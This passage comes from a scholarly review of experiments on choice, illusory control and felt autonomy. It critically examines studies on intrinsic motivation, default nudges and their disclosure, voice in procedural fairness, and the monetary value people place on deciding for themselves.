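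Other experimenters steered people toward one task because the choice group had to do the same task as the comparison group, and anyone who picked something else could not be used in the comparison. In a 1978 dissertation, New offered people six activities but mentioned that too few had picked the comedy tape so far and that it would be really helpful if they did, although the choice was up to them. Jagacinski (1978) offered a choice between tangrams (puzzles made of flat shapes) and division problems, expecting most people to prefer the tangrams. Patall and colleagues grouped such experiments separately and found that choice had an average effect of 0.20 on intrinsic motivation, against 0.51 in the yoked experiments. The interval around 0.20 runs from 0.03 to 0.37, so steered and lopsided choices seem to increase intrinsic motivation a little, though less than open ones.

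The comparison is not quite fair, because the yoked figure may include the benefit of getting the puzzles one likes. Patall and colleagues also found that yoked experiments tended to offer more choices, while steered ones more often involved rewards. Rewards unconnected with the choice eliminated its effect (−0.02 across five samples), and nearly did so for the children in Swann and Pittman's study. Moller, Deci and Ryan (2006) compared free and steered choice more directly. People who could choose freely persisted longer and performed better on a later task than people whom the experimenter had subtly pressured towards one option. In all these cases an experimenter said something that a participant could notice and resent. A default steers people without anyone saying anything, which may be why people often react to it differently.

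### Trivial choices and refused ones

Some experimenters made the choice trivial instead. Cordova and Lepper (1996) had children play a computer game that taught mathematics. Some children could choose their on-screen icon and names for themselves and their opponents, while for others the program appeared to assign these details at random. The sums were the same, but the children who had chosen enjoyed the game more (0.76 and 0.93 on two measures) and learned somewhat more from it (0.41).

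Dwyer (1995) gave participants even less choice. Adults in an aerobics class rated 12 pieces of music, and the experimenter told them that the class music would reflect their own and other people's preferences. Another group heard the same music without this announcement. Each person had at most a small share in the decision. Those who believed their ratings had counted were still much more interested in the class (effect size 0.98) and reported more effort (1.33). Wheeler tested the same idea with 60 people in 1992 and found smaller effects of 0.44 and 0.42.

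Patall and colleagues call choices like these instructionally irrelevant, because they do not change how well the task teaches. They compared these choices with other types, and also compared experiments by how they treated the people without a choice.

| | Samples | Fixed-effect average | Random-effects average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people chose** | | | |
| Details irrelevant to the task | 8 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
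| Their reward | 3 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| A version of the task | 8 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Details relevant to the task | 9 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| One activity out of several | 11 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| **How the comparison group was treated** | | | |
| Experimenter or chance assigned the option | 38 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Experimenter refused them a choice | 8 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Someone close to them chose, or so they believed | 7 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

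Irrelevant choices had the largest average effect. The difference between types of choice was statistically significant in the fixed-effect analysis but not in the random-effects one (p = 0.23). There were only eight samples, and one of them, a group of 41 children, had results so extreme that Patall and colleagues trimmed them, so the data do not establish that trivial choices work better than serious ones. They do suggest that trivial choices work, since the random-effects interval runs from 0.29 to 0.94. This matters for anyone who wants to motivate people without giving up control, such as a teacher, who could let her pupils name the spaceship while still setting every exercise herself.

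Patall and colleagues suggest that trivial choices may do so well because choosing takes effort, and a serious choice uses up energy that a trivial one leaves for the task. But people who made several choices in succession gained more (0.58) than people who made one (0.23), the opposite of what this explanation predicts, although the benefit may have dropped off after four. They also suggest that people may see an irrelevant choice as a way of expressing who they are. A child who picks her own name in a game may care about it more than an adult who classified the choice as irrelevant would expect. Experiments with irrelevant choices also tended to be yoked and to include many choices, and Patall and colleagues could not separate these features.

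Choosing also had a larger effect when the comparison group had faced a refusal, but only on the fixed-effect calculation. The two random-effects averages are practically identical, at 0.42 and 0.43. In the refusal experiments, people typically say which option they would like, and the experimenter then gives them a different one. This seems bound to put them off, and if it does, part of the apparent benefit of choice is really the harm of refusal.

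Three experiments, by Schraw, Flowerday and Reisetter (1998) and by Tafarodi and colleagues (1999 and 2002), allow a better test because they compared the same choosers both with people who had simply received an option and with people whose preference the experimenter had overruled. They provide nine pairs of effects on interest or enjoyment. In eight of the nine, choosers had a larger advantage over people who had simply received an option than over people who had been overruled. The groups were small and the nine pairs are not independent of each other, but the refusal explanation predicts the opposite pattern. The pattern they found also counts against refusal as the explanation for Swann and Pittman's results.

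Iyengar and Lepper (1999) varied who children believed had made a decision. Children in the United States solved anagrams, and those with a choice picked the topic from six. The experimenter told some of the other children that she had picked it for them, and told others that their mothers had. Among Asian American children, choosers spent more of the free period on anagrams than children whose topic the experimenter had supposedly picked (1.15), but less than children who believed their mothers had picked it (−1.06). Caucasian American children did best by a wide margin when they chose for themselves. Neither group of Asian American children without a choice had any control over the topic, yet their time on anagrams differed depending on who they thought had decided. This fits the view of autonomy as willingness, since a child may gladly endorse her mother's decision, and it counts against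 treating the children's enthusiasm as a sign of control.

### Picking from a menu and running the task

Reeve, Nix and Hamm (2003) argued that researchers had been studying the wrong kind of choice. They thought people's motivation benefits little from picking from a menu, such as an essay on plants or one on animals, and more from deciding how to carry out a task while doing it, including its method, pace and goals.

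In their first experiment, 186 adults either picked one of six versions of a task or had no choice. Those who picked spent no longer on the task in the free period (an effect of −0.02) and reported only slightly more interest and enjoyment (0.16). In the second experiment, 66 adults either picked from menus, picked from menus and set their own pace, or had no choice. On a measure that combined behaviour with self-report, the effect was 0.19 for menus alone and 1.04 for menus with control over pace. With about 22 people in each group, the 95 per cent intervals run roughly from −0.4 to 0.8 and from 0.4 to 1.7, so the advantage of setting one's own pace is plausible but far from certain.

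This is hard to reconcile with the pooled results, in which choices about relevant details, such as pace and goals, did no better than choices about irrelevant ones. Flowerday and Schraw (2003) also let people set their own pace. These people liked the task somewhat more, but they spent less time studying and were no more interested. Part of the disagreement is about how to classify experiments. Reeve and his colleagues count Cordova and Lepper's mathematics game as evidence for letting people run their own activity, while Patall and colleagues classify it as a choice of irrelevant details. Zuckerman and colleagues let people both pick from a menu and decide how long to spend on each puzzle, so their experiment cannot show which mattered.

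Reeve and his colleagues' distinction is still useful because one kind of choice is easier to fake than the other. An experimenter can offer a list of options that all have the same result. Control over pace is much harder to fake, because a person who slows down can see whether the work slows down with her. If people turned out to be motivated mainly by control over their own ongoing activity, staged choice would be a much weaker substitute for actual control than the aerobics class suggests.

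### Choosing when the task takes effort

*Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* (Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi, 2017) reports four experiments with Rutgers University undergraduates, which tested a choice that did not affect how hard people had to work. The students played a video game in which they fired "blasters" at aliens. To charge a blaster, they had to press a key quickly, 11 to 20 times for an easy one and 21 to 30 times for a hard one. The colour of a blaster indicated how hard it was to charge, but nobody told the students this. They rated how much they liked each blaster before and after the game, and the researchers recorded how often they charged one in time.

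The first experiment offered no choices and confirmed that students came to prefer the easy blasters. In the second, 34 students chose which of two easy blasters to use on half of the trials. The blasters differed slightly in colour but took the same effort, and choosing between them had no effect on motivation. Students succeeded on 94.2 per cent of the trials with a choice and 95 per cent of those without, and their liking for the two sets of blasters fell by the same 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. The third experiment added hard blasters, on the theory that students would value choosing more if they had something to avoid. Each choice was between two easy blasters or two hard ones, and choosing again had no effect. Liking for easy blasters rose by 1.11 points with a choice and 1.12 without.

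In the fourth experiment, half of the choices were real, letting students pick between an easy blaster and a hard one. Students now did slightly better when their choice didn't affect the effort required than when they had no choice, 95.5 against 93.6 per cent for the hard blasters. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues conclude that illusory control may not be enough when a task takes effort, and that a few real choices can make illusory ones effective.

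The null results in the second and third experiments are fairly clear, at least for this game. The positive result in the fourth is much less certain. The difference for hard blasters was about a third of a success in every 16 attempts. It was significant when the researchers left out the trials with real choices, but an analysis that included those trials found no differences. Students did no better on the real choices than on the illusory ones. The researchers also did not test whether the effect of illusory choice was larger in the fourth experiment than in the third, as their conclusion requires. They had no condition without effort, so they could not show that effort cancelled the benefit of choosing.

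They acknowledge that they did not ask students how much control they felt they had. The students may have seen through the illusory choices, or they may have felt in control without it making a difference. The first seems more likely, because each student played dozens of rounds and could compare the blasters. In most of the other experiments, people chose only once or a few times and could not learn what would have happened otherwise.

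### Short tasks with little at stake

These experiments can show that a small choice causes a change in interest, because the experimenter decides who gets it, but only over a short time. Most of the experiments that Patall and colleagues collected took a single session, and the rest took at most a few sessions over several weeks. Choosing had no reliable effect on how much people learned (0.10). Patall and colleagues expect that more frequent choices over a longer period would produce one, but experiments this short cannot test that.

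Free play is also an imperfect measure of interest, since people may persist to protect their self-esteem. Someone who has picked her own puzzle may feel more responsible for failing at it, and so spend longer on it without enjoying it more. Choice had similar average effects on behaviour and on self-reports (0.39 and 0.36), so such persistence probably does not explain the main result, though it could explain some individual results.

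The low stakes are a more serious limitation. The contribution (c) of actual control to wellbeing, apart from the feeling of control, is close to zero in a laboratory almost by design, because it hardly matters to someone's life whether she spends 20 minutes on one puzzle or another. The experiments may therefore be a reasonable guide to how staging a choice can affect a person's interest in a minor task. They provide almost no evidence of how much she would lose if someone staged her choice of medical treatment or job, where the wrong option could harm her for years.

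People in a laboratory have also agreed to follow instructions for an hour, so an experimenter who assigns them a puzzle takes away no choice they expected to have. A tenant or an employee often does expect to decide, and might react much more strongly to finding out that her decision made no real difference. In the free-play experiments, people find this out only afterwards, if at all, because the measure depends on their not knowing that anyone is watching. Researchers who give people a vote or the right to decide, and also ask how much control they feel they have, are better placed to study this reaction.

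## Experiments on nudges that measured how free people felt

A default, such as a pre-ticked list of amenities for a tenant, leaves every option open. Experiments on defaults therefore mostly test how steering a choice affects felt autonomy. They reveal little about people who have lost options or whose answers do not affect the outcome.

Defaults are useful for comparing felt freedom with actual influence because they often change many people's choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) estimated their average effect on choices at 0.68 standard deviations, though it varied a good deal between studies. An experimenter can give one group a form with a box already ticked and another the same form with the box blank, estimate how many people the default influenced, and compare how free the two groups felt. A difference in the groups' choices shows that the default influenced some people in the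 first group, whatever those people report.

### Imagining a default

People who only imagine a default tend to expect that it would make them feel less free. In 2020 Wachner and colleagues showed 455 people their list of 14 green amenities. Some saw the list with every box ticked, some with a line urging them to think of the environment and select as many as possible, and some with neither. Participants could not select any amenities. After explaining how the list had been presented, the researchers asked them how autonomous they would have felt, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.36 for the ticked list and 3.89 for each of the other two.

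The researchers also asked people how much pressure they felt to agree, from 0 to 100. The average was 50 for the ticked list, 38 for the written appeal and 23 for the plain list. So the appeal put some pressure on people without making them expect any less autonomy. They may have minded it less because they could see it and disagree with it, as the tenant can disagree with a friend who argues for solar panels. The appeal was a slogan, though, which gives people less to think about than an argument does.

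In the second experiment, 601 people imagined choosing between conventional electricity and a more expensive mix that was half green. Preselecting the green mix lowered expected autonomy from 3.72 to 3.31, but a note saying that most tenants had chosen that mix did not lower expected autonomy (3.88).

In the third experiment, with 750 people, Wachner and colleagues tested whether the explanation given to participants had lowered expected autonomy. For some participants, they removed the statement that people mostly do not notice nudges. Expected autonomy was 3.65 with no nudge, 3.48 with a default and the shortened explanation, and 3.22 with a default and the full explanation. Only the full-explanation group differed significantly from the no-nudge group, and the researchers concluded that the statement about not noticing was mainly responsible for people's fears about autonomy. This is plausible,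 but the conclusion depends on a difference between the two default groups, which was not significant (p = 0.094).

Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, then used a request that they could make both hypothetically and for real. They asked participants in an online questionnaire whether they would do a longer version, which took five more minutes for no extra pay. Among 451 people who only imagined being asked, expected autonomy was slightly lower when the longer version was the default (3.80, compared with 3.96), but the difference was not significant.

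A larger experiment found a clearer difference among people who imagined the request. Their expected autonomy was 3.90 without a default, 3.78 with one and 3.69 with one whose purpose the researchers explained. Again, only the explained default differed significantly from no default, so people seemed to expect less autonomy only when told what the default was for. But the explained and unexplained defaults again did not differ significantly from each other, so an unexplained default may also lower expected autonomy a little.

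These expectations matter to a government that wants to use nudges, because voters will judge the policy partly by imagining it. But they are a poor guide to what a nudged person feels. Wachner and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how strongly future events will affect them. Also, someone who reads how a default works and then imagines it is in a very different position from a tenant who signs a form in a hurry.

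### Meeting a default

*Experiencing default nudges* (Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström, 2024) reports three experiments in which 2,083 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, made a choice before being asked about it. In the first, people imagined moving into a flat with ten appliances, each available in a standard version or a green one that cost $1 to $7 more a month. One group got the green versions unless they opted out, another got the standard versions unless they opted in, and a third had to answer yes or no for each appliance, which the researchers call active choice.

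People chose an average of 3.38 green appliances when they had to opt in and 6.75 when they had to opt out. They rated six statements about how much control they had felt and how deliberately they had decided, on a scale from 1 to 9. Felt autonomy averaged 7.55 in the opt-in group and 7.88 in the opt-out group, but the difference was not significant.

The doubling of green choices slightly overstates the effect of the opt-out form, because the opt-in form steers people away from green choices. With active choice, people picked 4.23 green appliances on average, and the opt-out form added about two and a half to that.

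The first experiment also excluded people unevenly. The researchers dropped anyone who could not say afterwards how the form had worked, which left 60 people in the opt-out group and 115 in each of the others. Critics of nudging worry most about people who don't realise that a form comes with a default. Such people would probably have reported feeling free too, since they had not noticed the default, but their exclusion makes this impossible to check. Clearer instructions in the second experiment made the groups more even, and the 606 people who remained behaved in much the same way. This time the opt-out group felt slightly more autonomous than the opt-in group (7.84 against 7.49). Michaelsen and colleagues speculate that the default made it easier for people to choose what they preferred anyway, or that an unusual form reminded them that they were choosing.

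In the third experiment, 1,187 participants made a choice that had consequences. After rating how similar some shapes were, they received a 20-cent bonus, which they could keep or give to hurricane relief. When keeping it was the default, 25.9 per cent gave it away, compared with 35.5 per cent when they had to choose actively and 44.4 per cent when giving was the default. Felt autonomy was 7.90, 7.92 and 7.92, respectively.

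Michaelsen and colleagues pooled the three experiments and compared the opt-out groups with the active-choice groups. Felt autonomy was 0.035 standard deviations higher with the default (95 per cent confidence interval −0.072 to 0.143). Because a non-significant difference does not prove that there is none, they also ran a non-inferiority test and could rule out a drop in felt autonomy larger than 0.102 standard deviations. The threshold they chose was the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, and they acknowledge that they had no theoretical reason for treating it as negligible.

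An average can also hide a loss of felt autonomy among the people whom a default moved. In the donation experiment, the default raised giving by 8.9 percentage points over active choice, so if it put nobody off, it changed the decision of about nine people in a hundred. If each of those nine felt a full point less autonomous on the nine-point scale and everybody else felt the same as before, the group's average would fall by 0.09 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is less than the loss the researchers had decided to call negligible. They saw no cluster of unhappy people in the spread of ratings, but nine people in a hundred who had each dropped a point would be hard to spot. The objection is much weaker for the two experiments about the flat, where the default added so many appliances that it must have affected a large part of the group.

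The opt-out default did raise two other ratings. Compared with people who made an active choice, people with the default were 0.131 standard deviations more satisfied with their choice (interval 0.007 to 0.254) and scored 0.128 standard deviations higher on a scale of perceived threat to freedom of choice (interval 0.01 to 0.246). Most of the rise in perceived threat came from the donation experiment, where the average was 2.95 out of 9 with the default and 2.55 with active choice, and hardly anyone in either group objected to the format. The threat statements are about whether the form was meant to influence people, while the autonomy statements are about how the person decided. Some people apparently noticed the attempt to influence them and still thought they had decided for themselves.

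### A real request with no effect

Wachner and colleagues also made their request for five more minutes to 454 people who had to answer it. They preselected the longer version for one group, told another that most people had chosen it, and gave a third no nudge. The default raised the share who agreed from 45 to 61 per cent, but telling people what most others had chosen did not work (48 per cent agreed). Felt autonomy did not differ between the groups and averaged 3.83 out of 5.

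Afterwards the researchers told everyone that their answers had not affected the length of the questionnaire. The choice was therefore illusory, like some in the laboratory research on motivation, and participants rated their autonomy when they thought, or might have thought, that their answers counted. The experiment cannot show how this illusion affected felt autonomy, because none of the three groups controlled the outcome. It does show that people can report a good deal of autonomy over a request when someone has steered their answer and the answer has no effect.

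The larger experiment in 2021 included a second attempt with real answers, in which the default failed. The longer version attracted 43.4 per cent of people without a default, 49.5 per cent with one and 49.3 per cent with one that came with an explanation, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Felt autonomy did not differ between the groups either, but this can hardly show that defaults leave autonomy intact, because the default had no clear effect on people's choices. Wachner and colleagues made people wait at least ten seconds before submitting an answer, which may have weakened the default by giving them time to think.

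Among people who could remember how the researchers had presented the question, the unexplained default did work (45 against 61.6 per cent), and felt autonomy still did not change. This helps somewhat, but whether people remember a preselected box may depend on what they did with it, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

### An experiment that found a loss

A default clearly lowered felt autonomy in only one of these experiments, which was the smallest. Arvanitis, Kalliris and Kaminiotis (2019), in *Are defaults supportive of autonomy?*, told 139 psychology students at the University of Crete that the European Union was planning to pilot subsidised health insurance for postgraduates. The students compared either three or nine invented plans, which differed in price and coverage, and marked the one they would take. Half read that the European Union had preselected a plan and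 saw a tick beside it, though they could mark another. Among the students who saw the tick, 58 per cent chose the default plan, compared with 38.6 per cent of those who did not see it.

The questionnaire measured perceived choice, volition (acting willingly and without tension) and perceived locus of causality, using statements rated from 1 to 7. One statement about locus of causality was "I feel the selection I made is a product of my own thoughts". With three plans, the default lowered the locus of causality score from 6.16 to 5.06, close to a full standard deviation. With nine plans, the default made no difference to that score. It had no significant effect on perceived choice or volition with either number of plans.

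Arvanitis and colleagues had expected the default to do harm only with the shorter list. They reasoned that people can manage three plans on their own, so a default does something they could have done themselves, whereas with nine plans they may welcome the help. Because they predicted the result, it is a little less likely to be a fluke. But each group had only about 35 students, and of all the ratings tested, including perceived competence and vitality, only locus of causality changed. They argue that this loss is still important because students with a higher locus of causality also reported better motivation and more vitality. That is a correlation within the sample, though, and the default itself did not lower motivation or vitality.

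If the effect is real, it may be partly because the students read that the European Union had picked a plan, so they knew that an authority had an opinion. In the other experiments, a form arrived with something already selected. The statements also differed. The list of plans was the same length with or without a tick, so an accurate respondent had no reason to report less choice. But "a product of my own thoughts" is about what influenced the selection, and the tick did change that.

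Students who kept the default scored 4.83 for locus of causality, and students who marked another plan scored 5.88. Those who kept the default may have been able to tell that they had thought less, or confident students may both reject suggestions and give high ratings. The pattern was reversed in Michaelsen and colleagues' donation experiment, where people who did what the default encouraged felt more autonomous than people who did not, by 0.32 standard deviations. The gap was about as large in the groups without that default, so it seems to reflect something about people who give to charity.

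The table compares each default's effects on choices and felt autonomy. For Michaelsen and colleagues, the figures without a default come from the active-choice groups.

| Experiment | Choices without and with the default | Did the selection decide anything? | Felt autonomy without and with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvanitis and colleagues, three plans | 38.6% and 58% took the default plan (both list lengths together) | No, the plans were invented | 6.16 and 5.06 out of 7, for locus of causality |
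| Arvanitis and colleagues, nine plans | As above | No | No significant difference |
| Michaelsen and colleagues, flat, first experiment | 4.23 and 6.75 green appliances out of 10 | No, the flat was imaginary | 7.78 and 7.88 out of 9 |
| Michaelsen and colleagues, flat, second experiment | 4.72 and 7.46 | No | 7.72 and 7.84 |
| Michaelsen and colleagues, donation | 35.5% and 44.4% gave | Yes, 20 cents | 7.92 and 7.92 |
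| Wachner and colleagues, longer questionnaire, 454 people | 45% and 61% agreed | No, but participants learned this only afterwards | No significant difference |

In only one row did the choice definitely have an effect, and there it was worth 20 cents.

### Telling people about the nudge

Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If he is right, a default should lose much of its effect when people know about it, and their feeling of having chosen freely might depend on not knowing about it. Michaelsen and colleagues tested this in their second and third experiments. Before choosing, half of the participants read a short notice that the format of a choice can influence people and that this format would probably lead to more, fewer or an average number of green choices or donations.

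In the experiment about the flat, the notice changed neither people's choices nor their felt autonomy. In the donation experiment, the notice did not significantly change how many people gave, but felt autonomy was slightly lower with it (7.84 against 7.99) and perceived threat to freedom slightly higher (2.85 against 2.51). The drop in autonomy came mainly from the active-choice group, whose form had no default to disclose, so the notice may have made people a little wary regardless of what it said.

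Of the people who received the notice, 38 per cent in the second experiment and 47 per cent in the third failed a question about it. The second experiment still provides good evidence about those who passed. On average, they chose 7.31 green appliances with the opt-out default and 4.70 with active choice, and their felt autonomy was 7.84 with the default and 7.79 with active choice. Those given the default knew that the form would push them towards green appliances, and it apparently did, but they felt no less free than people given a neutral form.

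Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder studied 905 people online for *The influence of nudge transparency on the experience of autonomy*. *Transparency and nudging*, a review by Michaelsen (2024), reports that disclosing the nudge in this study changed neither felt autonomy nor satisfaction with the choice. It also reports that disclosure almost never made nudges less effective. The main exception among defaults with real stakes is a study by Gråd and colleagues (2021), in which disclosure cut the share of people who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus from 62 to 50 per cent.

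Michaelsen thinks the evidence is weaker than this near-unanimity suggests. In several studies, only about half of participants, or fewer, could answer a simple question about the disclosure. Many people also notice a default without being told about it, as 71 per cent of the students did in a study by Dhingra and colleagues (2012). If half of the informed group misses the disclosure and much of the uninformed group notices the default anyway, the two groups know nearly the same things and are unlikely to behave very differently.

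A disclosure can also influence people directly. Paunov and colleagues found that one of their disclosures influenced people more than the default it described, at least in the raw figures. In most of the experiments with real choices, the researcher set the default, would benefit if people complied, and approved their payment. A participant who reads that the form is meant to make her answer more questions may take this as an instruction. Michaelsen recommends running more experiments with organisations or government agencies, so that the researcher doesn't benefit from compliance.

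Field experiments are still rare. *Nudges can be both autonomy-preserving and effective* (2023) covers nudges to make healthcare staff use email less, including a rule of thumb and nudges that people apply to themselves. The researchers measured perceived autonomy in a survey experiment with 4,112 employees and objective effectiveness in a quasi-field experiment, so the evidence on feelings and behaviour comes from different settings. *The effect of a default nudge on experienced and expected autonomy* (2024), by Weijers, Wachner and de Koning, studied a default for food donation in the field. Most people approve of food donation, as they do of hurricane relief, and people may mind a nudge much less when they agree with its goal.

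In an experiment by Steffel and colleagues (2016), which Michaelsen describes, people imagined choosing amenities for a flat. Telling them about the default reduced how many luxury amenities they chose but not how many environmentally friendly ones. This is only one result from an imagined choice, but it fits the suspicion that people who learn about a default keep the selection if they agree with its purpose and change it if they do not.

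The timing of the disclosure also seems to matter. In two of the experiments that Michaelsen reviews, people who learned about a default before choosing thought no worse of whoever had set it. In two others, people learned about it only after choosing, and thought worse of that person.

Disclosure also fails to answer one objection to nudges. The philosopher Wilkinson argues that a decision goes wrong when it depends on things the person would not normally count as relevant, such as which box came ticked. If the tenant is told about the ticks but still pays for 14 amenities because they were ticked, the layout has determined her choice. Her choice would escape the objection only if she set the ticks aside or accepted them as advice.

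### Autonomy bias and who should judge

Michaelsen and colleagues discuss an awkward explanation of their results, which they call "autonomy bias". People may tend to see themselves as the source of their actions unless they have strong evidence to the contrary. If so, felt autonomy would stay near 7.9 out of 9 whether or not a form had steered people, and the steady ratings would reflect how people see themselves. The explanation is plausible because few people seem to believe that defaults affect their own choices.

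Some arrangements lower people's ratings of their own autonomy. The students in Crete felt less like the origin of their choice when the European Union had preselected a plan, and people who imagine a default that is explained to them expect to feel less autonomous. Bruns and Perino (2019) found that people saw a default as a greater threat to their freedom than a recommendation but a smaller one than a mandate. So people report a loss of autonomy when they can see something that would cause it. The worry is about steering they can't see, or can see but don't connect with their own decision.

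In defending the ratings, Michaelsen and colleagues take up the view that people are the best judges of their own autonomy. Someone who holds this view can deny that the bias is a problem, because on this view people who judge themselves autonomous are autonomous. The view draws on Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the term "nudge" and wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". It would also be presumptuous to tell a contented donor that she was not free.

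A woman who gave her 20 cents to hurricane relief under the opt-out default knows better than anyone whether she is glad she gave, so she has the authority Thaler and Sunstein give people to judge whether they are better off. But people have no special access to the causes of their choices, and she does not know whether she would have given under active choice. The donation rates, 44.4 per cent under the default and 35.5 per cent under active choice, suggest that about one in five of the donors in her group would not have, assuming the default put nobody off. Being one of those donors probably feels much the same as being one of the rest. The researchers can't tell which she is either, but they can estimate the proportion, and her own report doesn't improve that estimate.

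A self-determination theorist could reply that what caused the choice does not matter much. If autonomy means willingness, a donor who would happily stand by her gift after learning about the default was autonomous, even if the default led her to give. Michaelsen and colleagues make a similar argument, suggesting that participants may have approved of the charitable cause or treated the default as a recommendation. This seems right for many of the donors, but it does not follow for defaults in general, because a landlord who preselects luxury amenities is relying on tenants who would not stand by their choices.

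Van Gestel, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *Motivated by Default*, provide some evidence on whether defaults mainly help people do what they already want. In three experiments, using an imaginary online supermarket, the list of green amenities and the longer questionnaire, they measured both people's motivation and their choices. Both the default and autonomous motivation made people more likely to pick the healthy, green or helpful option. The default's effect did not depend significantly on motivation, so it seems to have influenced people who cared little about healthy food roughly as much as those who cared a lot. This is weak evidence that motivation made no difference to the default's effect, since detecting an interaction takes far more people than detecting a main effect, and the first experiment was planned around the main effect. Still, the result gives little support to the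 idea that defaults work by helping people do what they already want.

Michaelsen and colleagues also reply that some of their participants knew about the nudge. In the donation experiment, people who had read and understood the notice still felt highly autonomous when they had the opt-out default. They add that critics may be holding nudged people to a standard that hardly anyone meets in ordinary life, where adverts, habits and shop layouts influence people all the time. This is a fair point, because nobody could be autonomous if autonomy required knowing every cause of one's decisions.

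The donation experiment, however, is weak evidence about informed people whom a default has influenced. Among those who understood the notice, 42.6 per cent gave with the opt-out default and 41.9 per cent with active choice, so there is hardly any sign that the default influenced them, and they may have felt autonomous because they were autonomous. The people who understood the notice about the flat are better evidence, because they felt just as free and the default had a large effect on them, though none of them had to pay the rent.

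*Default Nudges From People's Experiences to Policymaking Implications* (2023), which Michaelsen later wrote with Cass Sunstein, draws a stronger conclusion, that the findings show default nudges as such to be "both ethical and effective". The evidence that they are effective is good, but the evidence that they are ethical consists largely of people saying that they felt free and did not mind. That settles the question only for readers who already think such reports should decide it. Michaelsen and colleagues had acknowledged this in their earlier paper, writing that their data would probably change nothing for someone who regards autonomy as an objective property.

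Even if people should judge their own autonomy, it matters when researchers ask them, because people should normally have the relevant facts before they judge. Wachner and colleagues asked participants to rate their autonomy before telling them that their answers had made no difference, and did not ask again.

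## Experiments that vary control and the feeling of control separately

Psychologists who study fairness have reversed Wachner and colleagues' order by asking people for an opinion when they already know it comes too late to affect the decision. Economists have measured what people will pay to make a decision themselves, and privacy researchers have tested whether people who feel more in control also run less risk. Most of this work lies outside self-determination research, but it comes closer to separating control from the feeling of control than the experiments on puzzles and defaults do.

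### A say that comes too late

In research on fairness, voice means a chance to state one's view to whoever is making a decision. People usually think a procedure is fairer when they have had voice. This may be because speaking up might influence the result, or because people value being heard for its own sake, perhaps as a sign that the person in charge takes them seriously. In most real procedures, both reasons could apply.

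Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated control from the feeling of control by varying when people could give their opinion. For *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), they gave 179 undergraduates a task with a goal that the experimenter set. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others gave it afterwards, and the rest had no chance to. Students who spoke afterwards rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke, and those who spoke beforehand rated it as fairer still. The students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of giving an opinion.

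Students who spoke afterwards had no more actual control over the goal than students who stayed silent, so influence cannot explain their higher ratings. They were also not deceived about this, unlike the resident choosing a design for the square. Similarly, residents might think a council was fairer if it admitted it had already signed but still asked for their views than if it asked nobody.

The students still rated voice after the decision lower than voice before it, so they also cared about having a chance of influence. But the early speakers had only a chance, since the experimenter set the goal in every case. An official who asks early and ignores every answer could therefore expect a higher rating than one who honestly asks late, at least until people find out that the answers were ignored.

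A fairness rating does not measure felt autonomy, however. A defendant can think his trial was fair without feeling that the verdict was his own. The students also spoke only once, about a goal for a short task. An employee whose manager repeatedly asks for her views on matters already settled might well come to find the requests insulting.

### The price of deciding

People give up nothing when they rate something, which is one reason economists prefer to watch what people do with money. Someone who gives up money to keep a decision she could have handed over may value deciding itself, or she may expect to decide better or to get something that suits her better. So the researcher has to work out what the decision is worth to her as a means to an outcome, and then see whether she pays more than that.

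In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) used a guessing game to vary control and the feeling of control separately, and analysed the results of 50 people. On each trial, participants saw two shapes and tried to pick the better one. In one block of trials, a correct pick earned £10 and a wrong one earned nothing. In another, a correct pick lost nothing and a wrong one lost £10. The researchers told participants to look for the rules, if any, that made some shapes better. There were no rules, and everyone succeeded on half of the practice trials. In the second part, participants could hand each pick to a computer "advisor". They saw its fee and how often it was right, and paid only if it picked correctly.

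Suppose an advisor is right 90 per cent of the time and charges £2. A participant who picks for herself can expect 0.5 × £10, or £5. If she delegates, she can expect 0.9 × (£10 − £2), or £7.20, so keeping the decision costs her £2.20 on average. (In their own example, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues subtract the whole fee whether or not the advisor is right, which would make delegating worth £7.) Someone who cared only about money would delegate whenever the expected payoff from doing so was more than £5, and the researchers made this true on half of the trials.

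Participants delegated on only 29 per cent of trials, for both gains and losses. They kept the decision almost half of the time (47 to 48 per cent) when delegating would have paid better, but delegated only 5 per cent of the time when keeping it would have paid better. Carelessness does not explain this difference, because careless people would have made both mistakes about equally often.

To put a monetary value on this, the researchers estimated each person's indifference point, the advisor value at which that person was as likely to delegate as not. For gains, it averaged £8.15. Participants could expect £5 from their own picks, so the difference, which the researchers call the control premium, was £3.15. The average participant would therefore have tended to turn down the advisor worth £7.20. For losses, participants could expect to lose £5 by picking for themselves, and they were indifferent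 only when an advisor would cut the expected loss to 82p, a premium of £4.18.

Part of this premium came from overconfidence. Participants thought they picked correctly about 57 per cent of the time, which would have made their own picks worth about £5.70. After the researchers allowed for each person's estimate, the premium was still £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. These amounts are large relative to a £10 prize, but they are the point at which people would have switched. Over all the trials, participants gave up an average of 71p per trial on gains and 68p on losses. Since their pay depended on the average of ten random trials, keeping control cost a typical participant roughly 70p.

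A participant's pick decided her payment, so she had control in that respect, but picking for herself worked no better than tossing a coin. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people value choosing in itself and knowingly pay for it. The evidence that participants knew they were paying is rather weak. Their estimates of how often they had delegated correctly were accurate on average, but someone can know that she got about a quarter of these decisions wrong without knowing that nearly all of her mistakes were in the same direction. Some participants may also have doubted the advisors' advertised success rates. The researchers suggest that delegating may have felt more uncertain than picking.

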